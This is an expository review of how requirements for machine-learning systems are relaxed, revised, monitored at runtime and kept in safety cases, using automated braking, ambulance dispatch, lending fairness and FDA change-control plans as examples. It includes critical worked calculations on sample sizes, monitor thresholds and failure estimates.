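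Langford and colleagues allow this relaxation when the vehicle travels slower than 10 metres per second, because it then has more time to react. Whether that is enough time depends on the brakes. The car in the opening example needs 13 metres to stop from that speed. To stop within 8 metres, it must travel slower than about 7.6 metres per second. Engineers who relax a specification therefore have to repeat the argument that it still satisfies R.

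Another weakness, visible in the MON field, is that the detector is the only source of information about obstacles. If it misses one, the system cannot detect that it has violated the requirement.

Whittle and colleagues' main example is a smart home that looks after a 65-year-old woman. They call a minimum intake of liquid life-critical, yet they relax the requirement that ensures it. The relaxed version requires the home to keep her intake as close as possible to the minimum and to reach the minimum "eventually". In their logic "eventually" has no deadline, so the home would comply even if she did not get enough to drink until next month. An invariant such as "within 24 hours" would set a deadline and still leave the home some flexibility during the day.

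*The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) objects that RELAX is vague because it lets a system satisfy a requirement only to a degree. Engineers can address this by requiring the degree to stay above a threshold, such as 0.5. The paper also argues that no requirement should be marked as less critical than another. This is less convincing, because a system that runs short of power or time has to give something up, and it is better for people to decide beforehand what that should be.

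### Requirements about other requirements

Engineers can relax a requirement by grading how well a system meets it or by limiting how often the system may fail to meet it. *Mixed-Variable Requirements Roadmaps and their Role in the Requirements Engineering* (2011) calls these fuzzy and probabilistic relaxation. Souza, Lapouchnian and colleagues (2011), in *Awareness Requirements for Adaptive Systems*, propose a simple way to limit failures using *awareness requirements*, which refer to the success or failure of another requirement or of a domain assumption. Their example is an ambulance dispatch system.

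| Subject | Awareness requirement |
|---|---|
| A task | Entering the emergency information never fails |
| A quality target | Each day, 60% of ambulances arrive within 10 minutes and 80% within 15 |
| A domain assumption | The communication networks work in 99% of cases |
| A trend | The monthly success rate in avoiding unnecessary extra ambulances does not fall twice in a row |
| Another awareness requirement | A weekly target for database searches succeeds at least 75% of the time over a month |

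The rule about communication networks is useful because it turns part of D into something the system can measure. The arrival target has the same gap as the error rates for pedestrian detectors. It doesn't limit how late the slowest 20% of ambulances can arrive, and those could all be going to the same district.

When the arrival target is missed, Souza and colleagues' system sends its users a message and lowers the target by ten points, to 50% within 10 minutes and 70% within 15. It is reasonable not to send users the same message again unless the service gets worse. But the rule has no lower limit, so six failures in a row would reduce the 10-minute target to zero. A safer design would keep the requirement at 60% and change only the threshold for sending messages.

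### Goal models in a running system

To adapt sensibly, a system needs a representation of why each requirement exists. A *goal model* provides this in a diagram that breaks a high-level goal, such as crossing a building site safely, into smaller goals until a component can achieve each one. An *obstacle* in the diagram is a condition that can prevent the system from achieving a goal, and engineers can attach a further goal to deal with it.

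MoDALAS, the framework in which the relaxed obstacle rule appears, keeps such a model in a running robot. Its rover uses a neural network to detect people and objects in camera images. A second network, the *behaviour oracle*, takes the same images and predicts how much the current conditions reduce the detector's recall. Langford and colleagues train this oracle on images with simulated rain, dust and lens flare. If the oracle predicts a drop of 5% to 10%, the rover slows down and keeps further away from objects. If it predicts a larger drop, the rover stops.

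In one of three scenarios, a dust cloud makes the rover slow down until the dust settles. In another, a lens flare makes it stop. In the remaining scenario, the original goals require a friction reading of 2 newtons and a tyre pressure of 221 kilopascals. The sensors give slightly different values, so these goals fail, but the relaxed versions are satisfied to degrees of 0.799 and 0.95. The parent goal's degree of satisfaction is the lower of the two, 0.799, which exceeds the threshold of 0.5.

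The published formulas imply that the friction reading was about 1.9 newtons and that the tyre pressure was off by only 0.7 kilopascals. Fuzzy logic was unnecessary for this decision because, with a threshold of 0.5, the relaxed goals accept exactly the same readings as an ordinary requirement for friction above 1.75 newtons and pressure between 214 and 228 kilopascals. The original goals were too strict because they had no tolerance.

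The scenarios show how the mechanism works but provide little evidence of safety. Langford and colleagues built a prototype on a laboratory robot, but pandemic restrictions prevented a full-scale experiment on a building site. They do not report how often the oracle is right. An oracle trained on rain, dust and lens flare may also misjudge snow.

*Anunnaki* (Langford, Zilberman and Cheng, 2024) describes a modular framework for coordinating learned components so that a system behaves acceptably under uncertain conditions. According to Bennaceur and colleagues, the framework too uses goal models and obstacles to adapt to the environment, but it does not use failures to revise the requirements. MoDALAS has the same limitation, since its rover loads the goal model at start-up and does not change it afterwards.

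### From a failure to a revised requirement

REAL (*Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn*), a framework that Bennaceur and colleagues published in June 2026, starts from failures and allows changes to D, S and R. Developers repeat its three phases.

They begin by searching for scenarios in which the system fails. A scenario is a list of settings θ, such as a child, a short distance and moderate fog. A grammar defines which actors, environments and behaviours can occur together, and an evolutionary algorithm varies the scenarios, favouring those that lead to collisions, late braking or unnecessary braking. A failure counts only if

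D(θ), S ⊭ R and θ is admissible,

where ⊭ means that the requirement does not follow. Admissible scenarios are physically plausible and lie within the ODD.

Next, the developers group similar failures and look for the obstacle behind each group. In the braking example, they found three: pedestrians who look small, poor contrast or a cluttered background, and fog. Formally, an obstacle O is a condition that holds in the failed scenario and implies that R is false. This definition is too strict for a detector that makes errors at random. When the car brakes more cautiously, children still look small, but the car stops for most of them. A pedestrian's small appearance therefore makes failure more likely but doesn't imply it.

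Finally, the developers choose a repair, which can change the data, the model, the rest of the system, or the requirements and domain assumptions. They then search for failures again. Bennaceur and colleagues tried five repairs on the simulated car, which had collided with children in every run of the failing scenarios.

| What changed | Repair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A larger version of the detector | Accuracy score up from 0.47 to 0.55; time per image up from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds; failures at short distances remained |
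| Data | Further training on 1,000 labelled child pedestrians | Collisions down from 100% to 0% in normal weather; successful braking in 50% fog up from 0% to 100% |
| Data | Further training with 50 examples of failures | Confidence up by less than 5%; failures with children and in fog remained |
| System | Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children down from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |
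| Requirements and assumptions | Explicit limits on visibility, response time and confidence, with graded guarantees | No measured result |

### What the braking experiments support

The contrast between 1,000 examples and 50 is the most useful result for planning a repair. A handful of failures may be enough to identify an obstacle but not to remove it. It is also encouraging that the cautious controller prevented most of the collisions without any new training.

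Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the larger model's failures to its slower response, but this explanation is less convincing. The model takes only 1.6 milliseconds longer per image, and a car at 36 km/h travels 1.6 centimetres in that time. Even a delay over ten images would add only 16 centimetres, so something else probably contributed.

The success of the 1,000 examples may not carry over to real roads. The original detector was trained on COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs, whereas the tests and the additional training images came from the CARLA driving simulator. The detector may have failed partly because it had not been trained on simulated children. In that case, the additional training would have taught it how the simulator draws children, which is of little help on a real street.

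The number of runs is also small. Two collisions in 25 runs give a standard 95% interval of about 1% to 26% for the true collision rate. Bennaceur and colleagues do not state how many runs the 0% figure is based on. Their earlier fog experiment used five runs for each type of pedestrian, and a car that still failed in 45% of such scenarios would pass five in a row about one time in 20. They also do not report how often the cautious controller braked unnecessarily, although a car that starts to brake at 30% confidence will probably brake for more shadows and lamp posts.

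The experiments do not test whether REAL works better than ordinary debugging. An engineer who noticed that the car kept failing to detect children would probably have added pictures of children without drawing a goal model. Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge that they made no such comparison, that they grouped the failures mainly by hand, and that no real stakeholders took part.

The revision process does not necessarily end. In an early version of the car, a larger model with different decision thresholds missed fewer children but braked unnecessarily more often. If a team then raised the threshold, the car would miss more children again, and the team could alternate between the two problems indefinitely. Bennaceur and colleagues leave open under what conditions the process would converge.

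### Repairing the system or lowering the standard?

A team can also end the search by changing what counts as a failure. If D, S ⊨ R holds, it also holds for any weaker requirement and for any stronger assumptions in D. For example, if D includes the assumption that there are no children on the road, every car satisfies the requirement to avoid children. Proving that D, S ⊨ R holds after a revision therefore doesn't show whether the team repaired the system or lowered the standard.

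Which failures REAL passes on for requirements analysis depends largely on who defines "admissible". Bennaceur and colleagues consider 50% fog a plausible driving condition, so failures in it count. If developers lowered the limit to 40%, the same failures would be classed as "spurious" and left out of the analysis, even though the car would be just as dangerous in 50% fog.

Some changes of this kind are justified. At 36 km/h, the car in the opening example cannot stop for somebody who steps out 5 metres in front of it, however good its detector is. "Never hit a pedestrian" therefore cannot be guaranteed, and a better requirement would be to avoid a collision whenever the car has room to stop and otherwise to reduce the speed of impact as far as possible. The car's braking distance justifies this revision, whereas a revision made only because the model failed the test is more suspect.

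Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) protects people only if the car stays within the new limits. A robotaxi company can suspend its service when fog is forecast, and a car can measure visibility and pull over when it is too low. But the company can't keep children off the streets, so excluding them from the ODD would only reclassify collisions with children as outside the ODD, without preventing them.

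The methods assign the decision to different people:

| Method | Who decides that a requirement may weaken? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| RELAX | Stakeholders, with help from a requirements engineer | Before deployment |
| Awareness requirements, in the ambulance example | The system, under a rule that developers wrote in advance | In operation, after it misses the target |
| MoDALAS | Developers choose the goals, and a domain expert sets the threshold | Before deployment |
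| REAL | Stakeholders and engineers | After a failure |

Neither RELAX nor REAL specifies which stakeholders must agree. In the smart-home study, Whittle and colleagues inferred the stakeholders' decisions from an existing description of the home. In the braking study, the researchers made the choices themselves. When a car's developers lower a requirement, they save money, but pedestrians bear the risk and probably have no part in the discussion.

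It seems sensible that the team whose model failed should not be the only one to approve a change to the requirements. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the team responsible for the vehicle must already be told when an AI system meets a requirement only for some inputs, and it can judge whether another safeguard covers the other inputs. Some changes may also need official approval.

REAL provides part of the record such a review needs, since it links each failure to an obstacle and each obstacle to a repair, but it does not specify a record of who accepted the remaining risk. The change to the requirements is also the least documented of the five repairs, because Bennaceur and colleagues list the kinds of limits they added but not the numbers. A reviewer would need the old and new wording, the reason for the change, the scenarios that no longer count and the name of the person who approved it. Developers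 should also test the system against both versions. Reporting that the car fails the old requirement in 25 of 25 runs and the new one in none would show that the improvement came from the wording.

### Requirements that change without a decision

REAL assumes that engineers have an up-to-date requirement to revise, but in industry the written requirement may already be out of date. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers about vehicle perception systems between March and June 2025. They use *requirements debt* to mean incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated requirements that accumulate because nobody has time to correct them. Like financial debt, it tends to cost more the longer a team leaves it.

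Saeeda and Abraham describe several ways in which it builds up:

- **Semantic drift:** developers retrain a model or give it new abilities, and the written requirements no longer match what it does.
- **Validation backlog:** new software arrives faster than engineers can check it.
- **Calibration debt:** a new camera or laser scanner has a different range or resolution, but nobody adjusts the software that combines the sensors' data.
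- **Compliance debt:** safety tests differ between countries, and the versions of a requirement drift apart.
- **Safety assurance lag:** the hazard analysis and its evidence describe an earlier design.

Semantic drift in effect weakens a requirement without anyone deciding to do so. Suppose a written requirement limits the miss rate for children to 7%, but after three rounds of retraining the team checks only the overall miss rate. The team has then dropped the limit in practice, even though it is still in the document.

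One machine-learning engineer said that when a new version of a model performs worse somewhere, the team must justify it by "an improvement somewhere else that may be more important". This rule is practical for a single release, but small losses can add up. If each of five releases raises the miss rate for children by one percentage point in exchange for better results on adults, a rate of 4% becomes 9%. Each release passes the comparison with the one before it, but the last two exceed the 7% limit. Teams also need to compare every release with the original requirement.

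The study is better evidence that requirements change than that debt accumulates. Many of the published quotations describe new technology or new rules, and the researchers infer the debt from them. For example, they support a claim about outdated verification with a remark that computing will move "into quantum in the future". They did not count outdated requirements or measure the harm these caused. The sample is also small and comes mainly from the Swedish car industry. The abstract mentions 13 companies, but the table of participants lists 11.

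Saeeda and Abraham recommend a *debt register*, a list of checks that a team has postponed and rules it does not yet meet. They have not tested the idea, but it would address a gap in REAL, which covers failures that developers have found but not checks they have yet to make. After a change of camera, for example, the register could list every requirement whose evidence came from the old one. It could also name who must repeat each test and set a date after which the car may not use the new camera unless that test has been repeated.

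## Can a running system be checked against its requirements?

A *runtime monitor* is a program that observes a running system and reports or acts when a stated condition fails. Engineers can turn some requirements into monitors almost word for word. Other requirements refer to facts the system cannot observe, such as the number of pedestrians its detector missed or whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan.

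### From a requirement to a monitor

To build a monitor, engineers choose a quantity that the system can measure, a window over which to measure it, a threshold and a response. The table shows possible choices for four requirements.

| Requirement | Quantity | Window | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake within two time steps when a pedestrian is close | The pedestrian and brake signals | Two steps | Brakes not applied | A separate controller brakes |
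| Drive only with at least 100 metres of visibility | Visibility reading | A few seconds | 130 metres | Pull over |
| Keep each sensor's error below 0.5, the limit of a robustness proof | Difference between two sensors of the same kind | One reading | 1.0 | Stop relying on the proof |
| Approve women at no less than 0.8 times the rate for men | Decisions and applicants' gender | Last 1,000 decisions | Ratio of 0.8 | A loan officer reviews new decisions |

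The braking rule is the easiest to monitor. The program starts a counter when `pedestrian_close` becomes true and reports a fault if the brakes are still off two steps later. No monitor can report a violation of a requirement that has no deadline, such as the smart home's rule that its resident must "eventually" drink enough.

A limit on missed pedestrians is harder to monitor because the car has no record of the pedestrians its detector missed. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues recommend monitoring *surrogates*, observable quantities that tend to change when the system fails. Developers list the inputs, outputs and intermediate results that could cause a violation of each requirement, and build monitors for the risky ones. They then test the monitors and, after deployment, keep logs to find failures that the monitors missed. The paper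 illustrates this with a design for a heart-disease diagnosis system but contains no new experiments.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues argue that a monitor is easier to test than a neural network, because the monitor only has to output yes or no. Developers can alter some images and check that the monitor flags them. But this only tests whether the monitor detects altered images, many of which the network may still classify correctly.

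### Safety: outputs, limits and unfamiliar inputs

Some output checks need no correct labels. For example, the rules that an object must keep its class from frame to frame and that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once work as well on the road as on a recorded dataset. In both settings, these rules do not reveal pedestrians that the detector misses.

Checks on the operational design domain (ODD) need a margin. Suppose the ODD requires 100 metres of visibility, the sensor can be wrong by 10 metres, and visibility can fall by 20 metres while the car pulls over. The monitor must then act at a reading of 130 metres. Engineers can also monitor how often conditions occur inside the ODD. In Salay and colleagues' calculation, crowded scenes made up about 4% of driving. If a car's log shows 8%, its engineers know they must recalculate the risk, even if nobody has labelled any detection errors.

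A third kind of check looks for inputs unlike those in the training data. One simple method converts each image into a short list of numbers and flags the image if its numbers are far from those of every training image. Developers can set the distance threshold using only familiar images, for example so that the monitor flags 1% of them. To find out how many unfamiliar images it catches, they need examples of those too. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) stresses the importance of data from outside the operational domain for this reason. A monitor that catches one kind of unfamiliar image, such as snow, may still miss another, such as smoke.

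False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. Suppose a detector processes ten frames a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong, or 3.6 an hour. A monitor that catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the good frames would raise about 39 alarms an hour, of which about three would be real. A car that stopped at every alarm would be useless. Waiting for five flagged frames in a row would remove many false alarms but could delay the response by half a second. At 36 km/h the car travels 5 metres in that time, which is most of the 7-metre margin in the opening braking example.

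*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluates its monitor by how much it increases safety and how much it reduces availability. Ordinary accuracy would count every perception error as equally hazardous, even though missing a pedestrian in the car's path is far more dangerous than missing one behind a fence.

### Robustness: drift and confidence

A robustness proof holds for disturbances up to a limit ε, so the most direct monitor measures the disturbance. If a car has two sensors for the same quantity and each is wrong by less than 0.5, their readings differ by less than 1. A larger difference proves that at least one sensor has exceeded the limit, but both could exceed it and still agree if they have aged in the same way.

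Teams often use *drift tests* to detect rain, glare and other changes that no single sensor measures. These tests compare recent data with a reference set, and their results depend heavily on the amount of data. Suppose 20% of the reference images show night scenes. If 20.5% of 100,000 new images show them, the difference is highly significant on a standard test, though it hardly matters. If 27% of 100 new images show them, the difference is not significant on the usual two-sided test at the 5% level. Both calculations assume that the images are independent, but successive video frames are not independent.

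Drift does not always cause harm, since a detector may work equally well in the new conditions. Harm can also occur without drift in the inputs. Under concept drift, for example, the same kinds of people may apply for loans but default more often, and a test that uses only the applications cannot detect this. A system can also cause harm when nothing has changed, for example if a detector has never recognised people in wheelchairs.

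Monitoring tends to focus on what is easy to observe. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources and found that input drift was among the most frequently monitored properties. Only two sources monitored concept drift, which usually requires knowing the true outcomes.

*Uncertainty estimates* are another surrogate. If a model's confidence is *calibrated*, so that it is right in 98% of cases when it is 98% confident, a team can estimate its error rate by subtracting its average confidence from 100%. But a model that is calibrated on test data may not stay calibrated in use. The two-sensor braking classifier converts the score 2x₁ − x₂ into a probability. If a broken sensor reports x₁ = 10 while x₂ is 0.5, the score is 19.5 and the classifier is more than 99.9999% confident that the car should brake. Its confidence is high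 because the reading is extreme, so a team also needs a check for unfamiliar inputs.

### Fairness: an estimate after every decision

Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, developed monitors that update a fairness estimate after each decision, giving an interval for the fairness measure and a level of confidence. The monitors need only the stream of applicants and decisions, not access to the model that makes the decisions. In experiments on lending and college admissions, each update took less than a millisecond.

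Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, explain the simplest case, in which a group's approval probability is constant. Let xₜ be 1 if the group's t-th applicant gets a loan and 0 otherwise. The monitor stores the average so far, Rₜ, and reports Rₜ ± εₜ:

Rₜ = (xₜ + (t − 1) Rₜ₋₁) / t

εₜ = √( ln(2/δ) / (2t) )

Here δ is the accepted chance of error, and εₜ is a margin of error, not the ε used for robustness. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 decisions, the margin is 4.3 percentage points.

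This guarantee is *pointwise*, meaning that at any one chosen moment, the interval contains the true probability with at least 95% probability. But the monitor produces a new interval after every decision, and in an endless run at least one will almost certainly be wrong. A *uniform* guarantee is stronger because it gives a 95% probability that every interval in the run is right. A bank that wants an alarm to sound whenever the interval shows a violation needs the uniform version, which has wider intervals.

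| Decisions in the group | Pointwise margin | Uniform margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±13.6 points | ±28.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | ±9.4 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | ±3.1 points |

Demographic parity compares two groups, so the uncertainties in their estimated rates add up. If the monitor allows a 2.5% chance of error for each group, it needs about 3,500 decisions in each group to distinguish an estimated gap of five percentage points from zero, even with pointwise margins.

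The share of applicants approved so far is a simple count and needs no assumptions. Inferring the underlying probability, or predicting future decisions, does need them, and Cano and colleagues state that no monitor can solve the general problem. A bank that will reject everybody from next year looks the same today as one that will not. Each type of monitor therefore assumes something about how the decisions arise:

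| Type of system | What the monitor assumes |
|---|---|
| Constant rate | Every decision is an independent draw with the same probability |
| Observed Markov chain | The next event depends only on the current state, which the monitor can observe, and the transition probabilities stay the same |
| Hidden Markov chain | The monitor sees only part of the state, the system has already settled into its long-run pattern, and somebody knows a limit on how long settling takes |
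| Additive change | Somebody knows how much each outcome shifts the rate |

In the hidden case, a wrong assumption can make a monitor's result wrong. Cano and colleagues describe a process that alternates between two coins, one with a 90% chance of heads and the other with 10%, and uses each for a long time before switching. The long-run share of heads is 50%, but a monitor that assumes a constant rate might observe only flips of the first coin and report a bias with high confidence.

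The monitor for hidden chains avoids this error by widening its margin according to the *mixing time* τ, roughly the number of steps the system needs to settle. For a simple rate, the pointwise formula in the paper implies a margin 3√τ times as wide as for a constant rate. With τ = 100, the monitor needs 900,000 decisions instead of 1,000 to reach a margin of 4.3 points. The limit on τ is an assumption about the domain, and it could be very large for a bank whose approvals follow the economic cycle.

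An average over all past decisions is also slow to reflect change. If a bank approves 50% of a group's first 10,000 applicants and 30% of the next 1,000, the constant-rate monitor reports 48%, plus or minus 1.3 points. An average over only the latest 1,000 decisions would show the drop to 30%, but with a margin of 4.3 points. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) addresses change more directly by estimating the gap between two groups' average credit scores after each lending event. These monitors need a model of the change, such as how many points a borrower gains by repaying and loses by defaulting.

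Missing data can be a bigger obstacle than the statistics. To monitor demographic parity, a bank must know each applicant's group, which it may not record or may have no legal right to collect. To compare approval rates among people who would repay, it must also know which rejected applicants would have repaid. Cano and colleagues' loan example assumes, as is usual in this research, that this becomes known even for applicants the bank rejects. A real bank could approve a random few of the applicants it would otherwise reject and see who repays, but it would have to accept the losses from those who don't.

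Cano and colleagues also describe *enforcers*, which change decisions to keep a fairness measure within a target range. One version intervenes only when the chance of meeting the target by the end of a period falls too low. This can guarantee that a group statistic meets its target, but two applicants with identical records may receive different decisions because one applied late in the period.

### The cost of knowing an error rate

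Even when true outcomes are available, a team needs a surprising number of them. Suppose a requirement allows a 1% error rate and the team wants to detect a rise to 2%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The standard approximation for a one-sided test gives

n = [ (1.645 √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 √(0.02 × 0.98)) / (0.02 − 0.01) ]² ≈ 792

or roughly 800 labelled cases. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Among 800 cases, the team would expect eight errors from a model that meets the requirement and 16 from one that makes twice as many, and it would raise the alarm at about 13.

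If the requirement applies to children and they make up 10% of pedestrians, the team must randomly sample about 8,000 pedestrians to get 800 children. A bank that makes 100 loans a month needs eight months to make 800 loans. If it then takes a year to see who defaults, the bank detects the problem after 20 months, having made another 1,200 loans with the same model.

Repeating the test makes a false alarm more likely. A model that meets its requirement has a 46% chance of failing at least one of 12 independent monthly tests. The uniform margins address the same problem.

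To detect a doubling of the failure rate, a team must observe long enough to expect about eight failures at the permitted rate, so rarer failures need proportionally more data. For a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, that means 800 million hours of driving. Neither monitoring nor testing can therefore confirm such a requirement directly. Monitoring can check more frequent events that the safety argument relies on, such as runs of frames in which the lane detector finds no markings.

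Acting on a monitor's warning can also remove the evidence needed to check that warning. If a monitor makes a car brake for a pedestrian, nobody learns whether the car would have hit them. Naveed and colleagues list corrective action, delay and missing records among the reasons why true outcomes are unavailable. Fifteen of their sources report this problem, and eight offer a partial solution, usually a surrogate measure. How far those surrogates can be trusted is still an open question.

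### Monitoring in practice

Practitioners often cannot say what a runtime monitor should check. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people, mostly from five companies in areas such as driving and telecommunications. Five of them had difficulty defining metrics for a monitor. A functional-safety manager said of model confidence, "that's really important. But what can actually go wrong here?" Heyn and colleagues recommend that teams establish how confidence relates to measured performance before they base a monitor on confidence.

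One interviewee could not inspect a model because the supplier would not reveal its details. The same person pointed out that a car has little computing power to spare for a monitor, and that requiring the monitor to confirm each detection makes the car miss more real objects. For example, if a detector finds 95% of pedestrians and the monitor confirms 98% of those, the car responds to only about 93%. Braking when either component detects a pedestrian would avoid this loss but cause more unnecessary braking.

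Another interviewee objected that safety had moved "from the model to the monitor", when it should depend on both. Heyn and colleagues suggest dividing the safety requirements between the two, which could also make the monitor smaller and faster. The sample is too small to show how common these problems are, but later work describes similar ones.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-4 from the US standards agency NIST, draws on 87 papers and three 2025 workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Participants wanted trusted standards, agreed baselines and thresholds, better ways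 to detect drift and more data with known correct answers.

The difficulties of checking a running system are largely requirements problems. If nobody wrote down an acceptable error rate before deployment, a monitor can show that the rate has changed but not whether it is still acceptable. Saeeda and Abraham describe how such gaps arise in vehicle perception. When a system that used to detect objects begins to predict their movements, people expect the predictions to be accurate and fast enough, but the team may never add these expectations to the written requirements. NIST AI 800-4, which focuses on generative AI, records what experts find difficult about monitoring but does not set the missing thresholds.

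There is also little evidence on how well monitors work in live systems. Of the 94 sources in the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 present an approach or a tool:

| Evidence that the monitor works | Sources |
|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 |
| Offline or controlled evaluation | 24 |
| Evaluation in live production | 9 |

Of the 45 sources without an evaluation, 42 are grey literature (material published outside academic journals and conferences), mostly the websites of monitoring tools. Some of these sites advertise how many teams use the product, which shows demand but not how many failures the product catches. The review excluded methods that practitioners had neither developed nor used, so it does not cover all research on monitors. The lack of evaluations is more worrying for that reason, because the review covers the tools closest to real use. Only one source concerns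 models that run on local devices, as a car's detector does.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review of 136 studies, found that methods for monitoring performance and drift were more mature than those for fairness and other aspects of responsible use. In the 2026 review, no source described monitoring the whole system, from incoming data to effects on users. Software usually detects problems and sends alerts, while people investigate the causes. The most common complaint, made in 31 sources, was that it was hard to find which part of the system had caused a problem.

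Engineers need to plan the response to an alarm as carefully as the threshold that triggers it. A NIST workshop participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". A written requirement for a monitor should name who receives the alarm, how quickly that person must act and what the system does in the meantime. Some teams retrain the model automatically. This may restore its accuracy, but engineers must then check the new model against every requirement again.

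## What happens to a safety case or an approval when something changes?

A safety case can become outdated as soon as it is finished, because each claim rests on evidence about one version of a model in one context. Suppose the developers of an automatic braking system tested version 3 of its pedestrian detector on dry city streets. If they install version 4, the evidence about the brakes still holds, but the evidence about the detector is for the old version. If they keep version 3 but the cars move to a rainier city, the evidence is still about the installed detector, but it doesn't cover wet streets.

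A change can give reason to doubt a claim without proving it false. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish *undercutting defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim, from *rebutting defeaters*, which are reasons to believe the opposite. A new version of the detector undercuts the claim that it misses at most 7% of pedestrians, so the claim needs new tests. A measured miss rate of 12% on the road rebuts the claim, and the response is then to repair the detector or limit where the car may drive.

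### Safety cases tied to measurements

In a *dynamic safety case*, which Denney, Pai and Habli published in 2015, engineers link the safety argument to data from operation and update it when the system or its environment changes. Engineers who follow UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, use *safety performance indicators* (SPIs) for this. An SPI ties a claim in the safety case to a measured quantity and a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the engineers must treat the claim as false and repair the argument, even if nobody has been hurt. An SPI therefore differs from a runtime monitor, which can protect a car at that moment but doesn't test the argument for deploying it.

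For example, a safety case might claim that the detector loses track of a pedestrian for five frames in a row at most once in 1,000 hours. A fleet that drives 10,000 hours a week should record at most about ten such gaps in that time. If it records 20, the claim is almost certainly false, since a fleet exactly at the limit would reach 20 in only about one week in 290. The company learns this within days, whereas a crash from the same cause might not happen for years. As with runtime monitors, though, pedestrians the detector never finds do not affect the SPI.

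### Estimating failure by situation

A violated threshold does not show how much the risk has changed. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes keeping a running estimate of how often a learned component fails in each situation. Evidence for the estimate can come from *shadow mode*, in which the component processes real data but does not control the car.

Engineers first divide the operational design domain into situations, such as "rainy, night". They then count the component's successes r and failures s in each one and convert the counts into an opinion in *subjective logic*, a form of probability theory that represents uncertainty explicitly:

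belief = r / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

estimated success rate = belief + a × uncertainty

Here a is the rate the engineers would assume without data, usually 0.5. The 2 is the weight of that assumption, which matters less as the counts grow.

Herd and colleagues applied the method to an object detector and 10,000 images from a public driving dataset. Each person in an image counted as one trial.

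| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The overall figure doesn't show how poor the result is in fog. Even 22 people are enough to suggest a real weakness there, though Herd and colleagues treat fog mainly as a gap in the data. If the trials are independent, a 95% interval for recall in fog runs from about 10% to 44%, well below 65%. They may not be, because several of the 22 people could be in the same photograph.

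Engineers combine the estimates for each situation into one figure for the component, weighting each estimate by how often its situation occurs. On this dataset the result is again 65.3%, but its uncertainty is 21 times that of the pooled estimate because it includes uncertainty about rare situations and about how common each situation is.

When the context changes but the model does not, adjusting the weights on the situations gives a new recall estimate without retesting the detector. Suppose a car meets only two of these situations, clear days and foggy dawns. If fog makes up 1% of its driving, the estimated recall is 64.6%. If the car moves to a coast where fog makes up 20%, the estimate falls to 57%.

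### Old evidence and wrong labels

New evidence updates the counts. If the car estimates an 80% chance that it is raining and a 20% chance that it is dry, a failure adds 0.8 to the count of failures in rain and 0.2 to the count in dry weather.

Under this rule, evidence from a common situation can outweigh evidence from a rare one. If the car gave every clear day a 1% chance of being foggy, the fog category would gain the equivalent of about 42 people from clear days. By the formulas above, the estimated recall in fog would rise from 25% to 51%, and the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030. Herd and colleagues' formulas therefore imply that mislabelling the weather produces overconfident estimates for rare situations. However, they tested mislabelling by moving evidence from clear days into other categories, and concluded that it makes situations look more alike but does not produce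 overconfident estimates.

Like the constant-rate fairness monitor, CUBICS never discounts old evidence, as Herd and colleagues acknowledge. If an update lowered the detector's recall on clear days from 65% to 50%, CUBICS would still report 62% after 1,000 more people, with less uncertainty than before the update. Resetting the counts for each new version would avoid this error, but a team that releases a version every month would never collect much evidence about any of them. A compromise is to give the old counts less weight, but the team would have to justify the weight it chose.

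Neither of the paper's experiments covers a system that changes. One used a fixed set of images. The other simulated 5,000 cycles in eight situations with constant failure rates, and the program always had correct information about which situation it was in. CUBICS recovered the true rates under these conditions, which shows that the calculation works when its assumptions hold.

### Change plans in the United States

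A developer can revise a safety case at any time, but some products also need official approval. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including much of the software that helps diagnose disease. A change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission. Since December 2022, the law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new submission.

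The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts of a plan:

- the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make
- the protocol for making them, which covers data, retraining, tests with acceptance criteria set in advance, and the release of updates
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together

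The FDA's August 2025 reissue keeps this structure and also explains when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The guidance is not binding, but the law generally treats a device that deviates from its authorised plan as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can have it seized.

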